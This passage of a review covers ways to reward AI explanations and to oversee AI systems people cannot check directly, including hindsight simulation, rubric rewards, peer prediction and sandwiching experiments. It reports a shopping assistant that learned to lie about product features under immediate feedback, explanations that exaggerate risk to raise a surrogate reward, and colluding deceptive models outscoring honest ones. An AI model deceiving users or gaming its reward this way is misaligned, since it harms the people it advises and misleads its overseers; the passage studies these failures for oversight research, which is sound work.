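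Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training programme in California with nine years of follow-up data. They set aside the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and predicted them from the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare data, using three other sites to link early results with late ones. The prediction came close to the effect measured from Riverside's actual long-term results, with standard errors 35% smaller. They suggest building a library of early measures that have matched long-term results in several studies, since surrogacy is hard to defend in any single case.

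### When an explanation improves only the early measure

An AI might explain to patients why they should take a daily pill to prevent strokes. The outcome that matters takes ten years to observe, so the trainer instead measures whether patients still take the pill after three months. In past records, 90% of patients who were still taking it then avoided a stroke over the next ten years, compared with 80% of those who had stopped. With no explanation, half of patients are still taking the pill at three months, so the predicted share who avoid a stroke is 85%.

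An honest explanation raises the share of patients taking the pill from half to 60%, and the prediction rises from 85% to 86%. A second explanation exaggerates the danger, which raises the share to 80% and the prediction to 88%. The second explanation therefore increases the reward three times as much, but it prevents hardly any strokes, because the patients it frightened stop taking the pill in the fourth month, when the fear has worn off.

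The Californian programme was one fixed treatment, whereas a training run tries thousands of explanations and keeps those that raise the prediction most. Surrogacy therefore has to hold for every explanation the model might find, because training will favour any for which surrogacy fails and the prediction is too high.

The early measure can mislead even if the treatment affects the late outcome only through it. Careful people are more likely to keep taking a pill and also more likely to exercise, so the pill looks more effective in the records than it is. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that such a hidden cause makes estimates too high, and that the early measure can rise while the late outcome falls (the surrogate paradox). *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a variant of the method for data with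 hidden causes.

Online platforms have a lot of experience using early measures to predict later results, since they run thousands of short experiments a year but care about effects over months or years. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. The participants agreed that it is rare for a change to help in the short run but harm in the long run. In 200 experiments at Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

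The exceptions are more relevant to explanations, because they often involved the quality of content. Facebook turned off some of its quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Bing deliberately made its search results worse for some users. They refined their queries more at first, but gradually came back less often. An explanation that flatters or alarms its readers is probably more like clickbait than like a typical change at Netflix.

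The workshop also found that a short-run version of the outcome itself is often hard to improve on. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), however, a policy chosen to maximise revenue over one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo, although an index built from early data matched the effect on 18-month revenue after the first month. Many participants doubted that early measures capture the whole effect. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, which for the pill would take ten years.

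### Letting a model play out the consequences

A trainer could also simulate the outcome instead of waiting for it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an AI shopping assistant this way in *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation). A customer chooses one of three products, such as televisions, or buys nothing. The assistant has a table of each product's price and eight features. The customer can't see the features, so they have to ask the assistant.

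Liang and colleagues measured how good the choice was. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the feature the customer needs scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest one scores 1.

In training, a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated both the customer and the outcome of the customer's choice. With immediate feedback, as is usual in RLHF, the simulated customer judged the assistant at the end of the conversation. With RLHS, the customer judged the assistant only after making a choice and finding out whether the product met the requirement.

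The assistant, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, learned to deceive when it was trained on immediate feedback. Customer satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average score of customers' choices fell to −0.71. When a customer needed 8K resolution and no television had it, the assistant claimed that two did. With training on simulated hindsight instead, customers' choices scored +0.18 on average. Satisfaction was only 0.41, as expected when an assistant tells customers that the shop doesn't have what they want.

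Then 200 people tried two assistants built from Llama 3, one trained with each kind of feedback.

| When the simulated customer gave feedback in training | People's rating after the chat (1–5) | Rating after learning the outcome | Score of their choice | Buyers who regretted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

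People rated the two assistants almost equally until they found out what they had bought, so a reward based on their first impressions could not have distinguished the assistants. This is good evidence for collecting feedback after people see the consequences of their decisions. The test covered only ten shopping scenarios and used prewritten replies.

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator doesn't have to be accurate. It generates an outcome for the customer's choice without access to the conversation, so nothing the assistant says can make a bad television look good. When the small assistant model replaced the 70-billion-parameter model as the simulator, the average choice still scored +0.12.

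That argument covers deception, but a mistaken simulator can also teach bad advice. If a simulator wrongly predicts that antibiotics cure colds, explanations that persuade patients to take them will earn a high reward, and the error will stay hidden because the simulated patients recover. This is especially likely when a model simulates outcomes for its own training, because its explanations and simulations come from the same mistaken beliefs. The shop couldn't reveal this problem because the table already listed every feature, so simulating the outcome took little more than looking one up. For a patient nobody has diagnosed, or an election in 2040, the simulator would have to supply the answer itself.

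The simulated customer is a second source of error. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) compared real buyers with copies of them simulated by GPT-4o mini. The copies predicted the buyers' responses correctly 61.6% of the time and did no better than chance for about a fifth of the people. Training a simulator on real behaviour can help, as HD-RL showed. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulated users on records of real conversations to produce private reactions and a rating at every turn. As a reward, these ratings worked as well as an outside AI judge and cut the computing needed for reinforcement learning by more than half. But the simulated user rates each turn before the advice has had any results, and Liang and colleagues' assistant learned to lie about televisions from feedback given that early.

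### Grading the research instead of the forecast

Outcomes are also flawed as rewards, because careless forecasters sometimes guess right. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) checked 150 research records that AI agents had produced while forecasting 30 live Polymarket questions. Agents that had made errors, such as overstating evidence, picked the right outcome about as often as agents that hadn't.

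Their alternative is to grade the research with a rubric, a fixed list of criteria, without waiting for the event. The forecasting model works in stages. At the end of each one, it writes its evidence, current probabilities and next steps in a notebook, then starts afresh from the notebook. Another language model, GLM-5.2, grades the stage without knowing how the event turned out. It applies three criteria under each of five headings: the search, the evidence, the reasoning, the probability and the notebook. The stage earns 0, 1 or 2 points on each criterion, and the reward is the total divided by the maximum of 30, so 22 points gives a reward of about 0.73. If the judge finds a serious fault, such as an invented fact, the reward is −1.

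Chai and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.6 model on 680 questions with two standard learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Training | 229 ForecastBench questions | 126 Polymarket questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| Rubric reward, no notebook | 0.197 (PPO), 0.179 (GRPO) | 0.238 (PPO), 0.162 (GRPO) |
| Examples of good notebook use, no rubric | 0.192 | 0.162 |
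| Examples, then rubric reward | 0.151 (PPO), 0.176 (GRPO) | 0.147 (PPO), 0.160 (GRPO) |

The best model beat GPT-5.5, which scored 0.184 and 0.205, but not the Polymarket price, which scored 0.134. The rubric's contribution is less clear. On the Polymarket questions, most of the improvement came before the model had received any rubric reward. The rubric then added 0.015 with one algorithm, which could easily be luck over 126 questions, and almost nothing with the other. The 0.041 gain with PPO on ForecastBench is harder to attribute to luck, although all those questions resolved within about two and a half weeks and their outcomes were probably not fully independent.

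Chai and colleagues prove that grading each stage can give the model the same training signal on average as rewarding the final outcome, with less noise. The proof assumes that each grade equals the change in the forecaster's expected final reward during that stage, though it allows for small errors. But checking whether the errors are small requires comparing grades with outcomes, and the rubric isn't designed to measure the change in expected reward. For example, a careful search that finds nothing useful can earn full marks without improving the forecast.

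The 150 research records could also support a different conclusion from Chai and colleagues'. If agents that made errors were right as often as the others, perhaps the errors matter little for accuracy, and a rubric that penalises them mainly makes the research look better. Thirty questions are too few to settle this, but people's ratings of forecasters' written reasons were also barely related to accuracy.

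A rubric rewards an explanation that does everything a careful forecaster would do, even if it leads to the wrong conclusion. The explanation can cite good sources, discuss the main counterargument and end on a moderate probability, yet misjudge which evidence matters. The rubric also lets the model use market prices as evidence. In one of Chai and colleagues' examples, the model's probability rose from 4% to 94% after it found new facts about a television series and a high price on Polymarket for the same event. A reader could find that price without an explanation.

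To evaluate explanations, the judge would have to grade something the reader does. After reading an explanation, people could write down the reasons for their forecast, and the judge could check whether they considered the counterevidence. This would reward explanations that improve people's reasoning, but it would not show that their forecasts were right.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

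A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but be quite sure that it isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such judgments as complementary labels, which identify a wrong answer instead of the right one.

The method requires questions with *K* possible answers and a specialist for each answer. For each question, the researcher picks one specialist at random and asks whether the correct answer is the one in that person's field. If the specialist says yes, the question has an ordinary label, and if not, the researcher can rule out one answer.

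Take four possible diagnoses, and an AI that is right about 70% of patients. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of three wrong diagnoses, and the specialist has ruled out one of those three at random. The AI will therefore name the ruled-out diagnosis for a third of its mistakes, or 10% of all patients, and avoid it for 90%. Running the calculation backwards gives the accuracy. If *w* is the share of cases in which the AI avoids the ruled-out answer, then

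accuracy = (*K* − 1)*w* − (*K* − 2)

which here is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. Nobody had to diagnose a single patient.

Each of these labels carries less information than an ordinary one, so matching the precision of one ordinary label takes 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* of them, where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the accuracy. At 70% accuracy, that is about 3.9 labels with four options and about 12.4 with ten. Yin and colleagues also used the estimated accuracy to guide an automatic search for better AI agents, and the agents improved.

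The formula assumes that the specialist is chosen at random, but a busy hospital might send every patient to the cardiologist first. Suppose the AI's real accuracy is 70%. If it never wrongly diagnoses a heart problem, it will always avoid the ruled-out answer, and its estimated accuracy will be 100%. If all its mistakes are wrong heart diagnoses, *w* will be 0.7 and the estimate will be 10%. Specialists can also be wrong, most likely about unusual cases in their own field, and a mistaken "no" counts against every explanation that leads readers to the truth.

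This substitute works with readers' decisions without any change. The reward is 1 if the reader avoids the ruled-out answer and 0 otherwise. With four options, an explanation that leads 70% of readers to the right diagnosis gets an average reward of 0.90, and one that leads 50% there gets 0.83. That gap is a third of what ordinary labels would give. The main limitation is that someone must list the possible answers in advance and find a specialist for each, which is feasible for a set of known diseases but much harder for a question like why a new product failed.

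### Cases on which experts agree

Most organisations have a record of what their experts decided. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, used the record of an American child-abuse hotline, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. Risk models are usually trained to predict whether the authorities later removed the child from the home, but that label misses children in danger whom a lesser intervention could protect.

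De-Arteaga and colleagues use the workers' decisions as the label where the workers would agree with one another, and the recorded outcome everywhere else. Only one worker handled each call, so the researchers have to infer where the workers would agree. They first train a model to predict the workers' decisions. Then, for each confident prediction, they estimate how much each worker's past decisions contributed to it. They infer agreement if the prediction rests on many workers' decisions rather than only one or two.

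The workers recognised some high-risk cases that the usual label missed, and the method was significantly more precise on those cases. It also helps with selective labels. When workers always decline to investigate a certain kind of call, no outcome is recorded, and their shared judgment is the only label available.

A shared mistake would be hardest to find where experts agree and nobody observes the outcome. If every worker dismisses reports about a certain kind of family, nobody visits those homes or learns that the workers were wrong. If the workers' agreement is then used as the right answer, an explanation that persuades a new worker to investigate would lose reward. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that experts may agree because they share false beliefs or biases, and that the data alone can't rule this out. They suggest checking whether the labels treat demographic groups differently.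 This check can raise suspicion, but it can't prove that the experts were right.

Relying on expert agreement also selects the easier cases. Explanations that help a trainee see what every experienced worker sees are useful, but the reward from these cases doesn't show whether the model can explain cases on which experts disagree.

### Scoring an answer by how well it predicts other answers

In peer prediction, a trainer scores one person's or model's answer by how much it helps to predict someone else's answer to the same question. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply this to language models. Several models answer a question. A separate and possibly much weaker model, here called the scorer, estimates how likely it was that model *t* would give its answer *A*ₜ, first without help and then after reading model *s*'s answer *A*ₛ. The reward for model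 *s* is

log Pr(*A*ₜ | *A*ₛ) − log Pr(*A*ₜ)

averaged over all the models whose answers the scorer predicts. No term in it refers to the right answer.

For example, two engineers inspect a bridge that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Before reading the first engineer's report, the scorer gives a 50% chance that the second will say "safe". If the first engineer says "safe", that chance rises to 68%. The first engineer therefore earns log(0.68/0.5), about 0.31, when the two agree, and log(0.32/0.5), about −0.45, when they don't.

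| What the first engineer reports | How often the two agree | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| The honest finding | 68% | 0.07 |
| Nothing informative | – | 0 |
| The result of a coin toss | 50% | −0.07 |
| The opposite of the finding | 32% | −0.21 |

Qiu and colleagues restate a classical theorem that generalizes this. If everyone involved, including the scorer, shares a prior, meaning the same beliefs about how people's answers tend to go together, then honesty is an equilibrium, so nobody can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest. No other equilibrium gives a higher reward on average. Because a shared prior is a strong requirement, they also prove a weaker version. If people's priors differ but come from the same population, and there are enough participants and scorers, nobody can gain more than a little by lying.

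They tested the method as a training reward. First they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. Then four copies of Llama, one of them told to deceive, answered questions from 85 fields, and a 135-million-parameter scorer ranked the answers. Training the less accurate model to prefer the highest-scoring answers to the lowest-scoring ones restored most of the accuracy it had lost. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well.

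A scorer that small can hardly answer the questions itself, and Qiu and colleagues found that this helps. A strong scorer can predict the other answers on its own, so an honest answer adds little. A weak scorer has to rely on what it reads, so a lie does more damage to its predictions. Qiu and colleagues saw the same pattern with Wen and colleagues' model, which had learned to mislead people through RLHF without anyone asking it to.

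### Can people who share a mistake score well?

Suppose that both engineers skip the inspection and copy an old report that is right 60% of the time. Once the scorer has learned that their answers always match, each of them earns log(1/0.5), or about 0.69, on every bridge. That is ten times their average when they inspected the bridges. A third engineer who tests every bridge and is always right agrees with the copiers 60% of the time, and averages about 0.02 when scored against them.

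The theorem doesn't prevent this, because it concerns whether people report what they believe, and the copiers do believe the old report. The careful engineer can recover the lost points by writing that the old report says "safe" but that the bridge failed its test, because mentioning the old report lets the scorer predict the copiers' answers. Qiu and colleagues similarly note that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. But the engineer would earn just as much by quoting the old report and leaving out the test.

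Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four copies of Llama, some of them deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter scorer, a lone liar scored worse than the honest models, but liars scored better than the honest ones once they made up half the group. With a 0.36-billion-parameter scorer, honest answers mostly scored better, and the results were mixed only when three of the four models were lying. A small scorer therefore offers some protection, though Qiu and colleagues say they have no guarantee against groups that collude. The training experiment had three honest models for every deceptive one, so it didn't test groups where at least half the models lie.

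The scorer's size affects how well its scores track correctness, as well as honesty. On individual questions, the scores had a correlation of 0.19 with whether the answer was right when the scorer had half a billion parameters, and −0.16 when it had 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a yes-or-no quantity tend to be low, but that can't explain a negative one. For averages over whole subjects, the correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Peer prediction therefore worked best in subjects where a trainer can often check the answers anyway. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because models' prior beliefs differ less in scientific and technical subjects. Models trained on similar text may also have absorbed the same popular errors about general knowledge.

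### Scoring explanations through their readers

Qiu and colleagues score answers that models write, and no person reads them. To reward an explanation through its readers, the trainer would have to score a reader's decision by how well it predicts someone else's decision, which requires at least two changes to their method.

The comparison has to be with someone who has not read the explanation and who studied the case separately, preferably with different evidence. If both people had read the same explanation, a persuasive one would lead them to the same decision and earn 0.69 whether that decision was right or wrong.

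The scorer's expectations also have to stay fixed during training. Suppose readers without an explanation judge bridges correctly 60% of the time, and the trainer compares their judgments with those of an independent engineer who is right 80% of the time. They will agree 56% of the time. If the scorer keeps expecting 56% agreement, an explanation that makes readers 90% accurate gets an average reward of about 0.05, and one that makes them 10% accurate gets about −0.07. But if the trainer keeps updating the scorer on readers' new decisions, it will learn that misled readers usually disagree with the engineer. It can then predict the engineer's judgment from misled readers' decisions as well as from those of well-informed readers, so both explanations get 0.12.

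With a fixed scorer, the average reward rises linearly with the share of readers who match the engineer. The trainer would therefore get the same ranking of explanations by treating the engineer's answer as a label that is wrong 20% of the time, and the theorem about honesty would add nothing. The reward would fail like any other reward based on faulty labels. For example, if the engineer and the explaining model had learned from the same old report, the explanations that repeated its errors would earn the highest rewards.

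## Can people judge work that only experts can check, if an AI helps them?

A tenant may want to know whether a landlord can keep the deposit. A housing lawyer could read the lease and give the right answer, but the tenant may not be able to afford a lawyer and probably can't tell a sound legal argument from a bad one. An AI could help by explaining the lease well enough for the tenant to reach the lawyer's conclusion.

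Researchers in scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, have another reason to study such cases. If AI help lets people judge work that is otherwise beyond them, similar help might let them supervise a system that knows more than any expert. For now, an expert can still check whether they judged correctly.

### How a sandwiching experiment works

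In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed a test called sandwiching. The name refers to the position of the model, between people who know less about a task than it does and people who know more. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the proposal into an experimental design with three roles:

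- The non-experts understand what the task is and want to do it well, but can't do it reliably or check whether the model has.
- The model has most of the necessary knowledge, but doesn't reliably give good answers when someone simply asks.
- The experts can do the task and can recognise when somebody else has done it.

For example, a group of people with no medical training might try to get good medical advice out of a language model. They can question it, compare its answers or retrain it, but they can't ask a doctor or open a medical textbook. When they are satisfied with the advice, doctors grade it.

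The doctors' answers stay hidden because the experiment imitates a future in which a model knows more than every doctor. If the group could consult a doctor halfway through, a good result might only reflect the doctor's help. The group also has to decide for itself when its method is reliable enough, which is one of the hardest parts of supervising a more capable system.

Researchers can then change the method and try again, but each attempt adds a little expert knowledge to the method, because they keep the versions that experts graded highly. After many attempts, the method they end up with may suit only the task they used. Bowman and colleagues therefore aim for methods that work on the first attempt, across many tasks, without expert feedback.

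### Two uses for the expert's answer

Suppose a lawyer has confirmed that the tenant's lease does not let the landlord keep the deposit. A model writes an explanation wrongly concluding that the lease does allow this, citing a rule that sounds relevant but isn't. Of 100 people without legal training who read the explanation, 80 believe it. The model also writes a correct explanation, which has to cover an awkward exception and convinces only 60 out of 100.

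| Explanation | Readers who believe it | Reward for matching the lawyer's answer | Reward for being believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong: the landlord can keep the deposit | 80% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Right: the landlord can't | 60% | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A trainer who uses the lawyer's answer as the label gives the wrong explanation a reward of 0.2 and the right one 0.6, so training favours the right one. This outcome-grounded reward, as in HD-RL, works even though none of the readers can check the law.

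A trainer who rewards explanations for being believed gives the wrong explanation a reward of 0.8, so training favours it. Researchers call the reader here a judge, meaning a recipient who decides whether an AI system's answer is right. The lawyer can still check a sample of leases and count how often judges believed a wrong explanation. This audit would show the developer that the judges are unreliable, but it wouldn't change the reward already given to the wrong explanation.

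When an AI's reward is the judge's verdict, only the judging procedure ties that reward to the truth. The procedure sets what judges see, what they can ask and how long they have. A good procedure would make false explanations harder to believe than true ones. Training on verdicts needs no expert, so it could in principle be used on questions that no expert can answer. Researchers can use sandwiching to test the procedure on questions that experts can still answer.

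### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, ran the first sandwiching experiment in 2022. They simplified Cotra's design by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by using the answer keys of two existing tests instead of live experts. The model, a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, is long obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

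One test, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. The other, QuALITY, asks about stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes per question, so they needed the model to find the relevant passages.

Five people took each test, answering 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it. One person in each group did so well without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY) that the researchers left both out of the results. They reasoned that people who outperform the model don't fit the role of non-expert. Excluding them also made it harder to notice cases where the model doesn't help.

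| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model beat the best result from the model alone by about 10 points on each test. They reported asking for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, and resetting the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself. On QuALITY they asked it for quotations they could look up in the story.

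The model also raised people's average confidence on MMLU from 54% to 80%. On 84 of the 100 questions, the four people's combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but it was right on only 81% of those 84. If the reward had been based on this vote, about 16 wrong answers would have received a nearly full reward.

Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which real supervisors of a superhuman system couldn't. Their accuracy barely changed between the first and second halves of the work, so the feedback probably taught them little about the subjects. But it meant they didn't have to work out for themselves which methods to trust.

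### Checking the model, or just filling gaps?

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' data and found that, on MMLU, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. This pattern is hard to reconcile with careful cross-examination. Recchia and colleagues suggest that part of the gain came from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer on the rest.

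The pattern is weak evidence by itself, because people probably also talk longer about harder questions. But a rough calculation shows that the simple strategy could account for the whole gain on MMLU. Suppose that people alone know the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guess among the four options on the rest. Their 57.2% accuracy then gives

*k* + (1 − *k*) × 0.25 = 0.572

so *k* is about 0.43. If they accept the model's answer on the other 57% of the questions, and the model is right on 57.2% of those, their accuracy will be

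0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.756

The actual figure was 75.4%. The calculation assumes that the model does equally well on questions people know and questions they don't. If it does worse on the questions they don't know, the strategy gains less and something else must have helped.

On QuALITY, the same calculation gives about 72%, almost five points below the actual 76.8%. Recchia and colleagues found no link there between conversation length and answer accuracy. Perhaps the extra points came from real checking, since people could compare a quotation with the story, whereas the MMLU participants had nothing to compare the model's claims with.

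The difference matters because the simple strategy stops working once the model knows everything people know. People could then contribute only if they were able to recognise its mistakes.

### Questions on which people know almost nothing

Recchia and colleagues then ran a study using questions that people would know little about. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four questions with two possible answers, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model, GPT-3.5, had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants knew it was right most of the time but not always.

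Participants first gave a probability for each answer, then questioned the model for as long as they liked and gave a new probability. Half of them also read two arguments by the model, one for each answer, before asking questions.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, but the model alone was right 75% of the time. Participants answered correctly on 72 of the 192 questions that the model got wrong. Given their overall accuracy, they must also have answered incorrectly on about 100 of the 576 questions that the model got right, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer.

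In 40 of the 72 successes, participants did question the model well, catching it in a contradiction, piecing together the answer from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. Looking for contradictions works against a model that makes inconsistent errors, but Recchia and colleagues point out that it would probably fail against a skilled deceiver or a consistently mistaken model.

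The arguments for both answers made no significant difference overall, with 73% accuracy for people who read them and 69% for people who didn't. In an analysis that the researchers hadn't planned, people who read both arguments were more accurate on the questions that the model had got wrong. (Debate experiments, in which two AI systems argue before a judge, develop the same idea much further.)

Recchia and colleagues also tried to copy the participants' skill by giving GPT-3.5 a record of each person's conversations and telling it to question itself in the same way on 72 new questions. The best record raised its accuracy from 75% to 84.9%, just short of the 10-point gain that would have earned a bonus. The gain came mostly because that person's long conversations had made the model reconsider its first answer.

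### Looking things up

People in that study could check the model's claims only by asking it more questions. In Recchia and colleagues' next study, 106 freelancers could search the web. Each answered 48 two-option questions on similar subjects over several weeks and earned at least $840. For every question, they gave a first probability and then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were right 75% of the time. They gave a second probability, searched for about 20 minutes without AI tools, and gave a final one. Half of them also saw a list of questions that GPT-4 suggested they research.

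People who had the list were right 73% of the time, and people without it 74%. Experts who reviewed the lists thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help. A separate group of ten people, who searched without seeing any AI output, were right 73% of the time.

The groups had similar averages, but individual scores varied much more among the ten. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two scored only 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answer may have pulled people's scores towards its own 75%, helping the weakest and holding back the strongest. Ten people are too few to be sure, and the researchers didn't assign people to this group at random.

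Searching made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, including in a later batch of participants who earned $15 for every correct answer. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so searching helped a little. Recchia and colleagues attribute the misplaced confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong legal answer may describe three rules correctly and misapply a fourth, and someone who looks up the first three will be reassured.

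This suggests that giving judges more time won't necessarily improve a verdict-based reward. In this study, wrong answers would have received higher rewards after judges researched them for 20 minutes than after a first reading.

### Which parts of an AI's work should people see?

Recchia and colleagues' freelancers all saw the AI's conclusion before they started checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested what happens when people see only part of an AI's work. They used 1,918 sentences from real answers by Google's chatbot, and the task was to decide whether each was accurate. The label for each sentence was the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers.

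The researchers also built an AI fact-checker from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of valid runs that agreed with this verdict as the fact-checker's confidence.

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and people recruited online were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time and people did better, so Jain and colleagues focused on these. They ran ten versions of the task, with about 72 people in each. One version offered no help, eight showed different parts of the AI's work, and one showed a case for each verdict, as in a short debate.

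The only version that clearly raised accuracy showed the AI's search results and chosen quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict. The table compares that version with no help and with a version that also showed the reasoning and verdict. The last column and the 45% are estimates calculated from the other figures.

| What people saw | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Same verdict as the AI |
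|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% | about 58% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% | about 62% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% | about 74% |

The quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right but misled many people when it was wrong, which Jain and colleagues call over-reliance. People also over-relied on the AI when they saw only its verdict and confidence. A bonus for accuracy didn't eliminate over-reliance. The debate version caused no over-reliance, but people who saw it were no more accurate than people without help.

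The kind of help that earned the most reward would depend on how the expert labels were used. If the AI were rewarded for people's accuracy, the search results and quotations would earn the most. If it were rewarded for people's agreement with its verdict, the version with the reasoning and verdict would earn the most by a wide margin, even though it made people less accurate than the quotations alone. An audit against the labels would reveal the problem, but training on agreement would keep pushing the AI towards this kind of help.

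### Sending each case to the AI or to people

Jain and colleagues also combined the two sets of verdicts, keeping the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and using a majority vote of people on the other 280 sentences. The vote was right on 71.3% of these, compared with 60.5% for the AI. This gave about 30 more correct verdicts and raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%. When the voters could see the AI's search results and quotations, accuracy reached 91.3%.

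Practice probably accounts for part of that last step, because the researchers had opened the later round to people who had already done the task. Experience matters a lot in this task. In a third round, people without help were right 74.1% of the time on the 280 sentences, up from 67.3%. Combining their votes with the AI's verdicts gave 90.3%, and adding the quotations raised that only to 90.5%. Showing experienced people everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered their accuracy on these sentences to 70.0%.

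The more lasting gain therefore came from sending people only the cases where the AI was unsure. This depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain may be a little smaller on new ones.

### Asking people only what they can answer

Another way to help non-experts is to ask them simple questions during planning instead of asking for a verdict on finished work. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, tried this with website planning. A user starts with a vague request, such as a site for sharing recipes. The system breaks the project into small parts and asks about each, mostly by having the user choose between options or rank them. Users can also answer "don't know" or "don't care". The system then writes a detailed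 list of requirements.

Zhou and colleagues scored each list by the share of items it satisfied in a hidden requirements document. With GPT-5, the system scored 67%, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation and 48% with no conversation. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored 55%, compared with 36% after an ordinary conversation. They emphasise this 54% relative improvement, but the ordinary conversation was a weak comparison because Gemini scored 46% with no conversation.

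In the main tests, another language model played the user and could see the hidden document, so the user knew what the website should be like and needed help only to express it. That is much easier than judging a legal argument. Zhou and colleagues also used users' feedback as a reward for reinforcement learning. Feedback is a safer reward here than on the lease, because people are the best available authority on what they want their own website to do, but not on legal rules.

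### What expert answers cost

The main objection to using experts' answers as the reward is that they are expensive, so the method seems to require what is scarce. HD-RL trained its explanation model on about 1,130 labelled posts. Labelling the same number of legal cases, with three lawyers each spending 15 minutes per case, would take about 850 hours of lawyers' time. The project would also need thousands of decisions by non-experts to fit a simulator.

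But the lawyers need to label each case only once, and the trained model can then help people with cases that no lawyer has time to read. An audit needs fewer labels, because a random sample of 250 cases is enough to estimate accuracy to within about 5 points. Partial answers can further reduce the number of full expert answers needed. Yin and colleagues derive estimates that combine a few full expert answers with many judgments from specialists who can only rule an answer out.

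Someone with 1,130 expert answers could also use them to train the model to answer correctly, and then tell people to follow it. That makes sense when a person doesn't need to make the decision. But the HD-RL experiment showed that when a person does decide, an accurate model doesn't automatically make that person accurate. The Google DeepMind experiments also suggest that people can contribute when the model is unsure, even if the model is better than they are on average.

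Expert answers are also imperfect. If each of Jain and colleagues' three fact-checkers was right 90% of the time and they made their mistakes independently, their majority verdict would be wrong on about 3% of sentences, or 54 of the 1,918. That is more than the 30 sentences gained by sending uncertain cases to people without AI help. Wrong labels wouldn't necessarily favour one method over another, but because the fact-checkers were also human, they may have misjudged the same sentences as the participants, which would make human judgment look better than it was. Jain and colleagues checked some of the labels by hand and found them very accurate, which makes a large distortion less likely.

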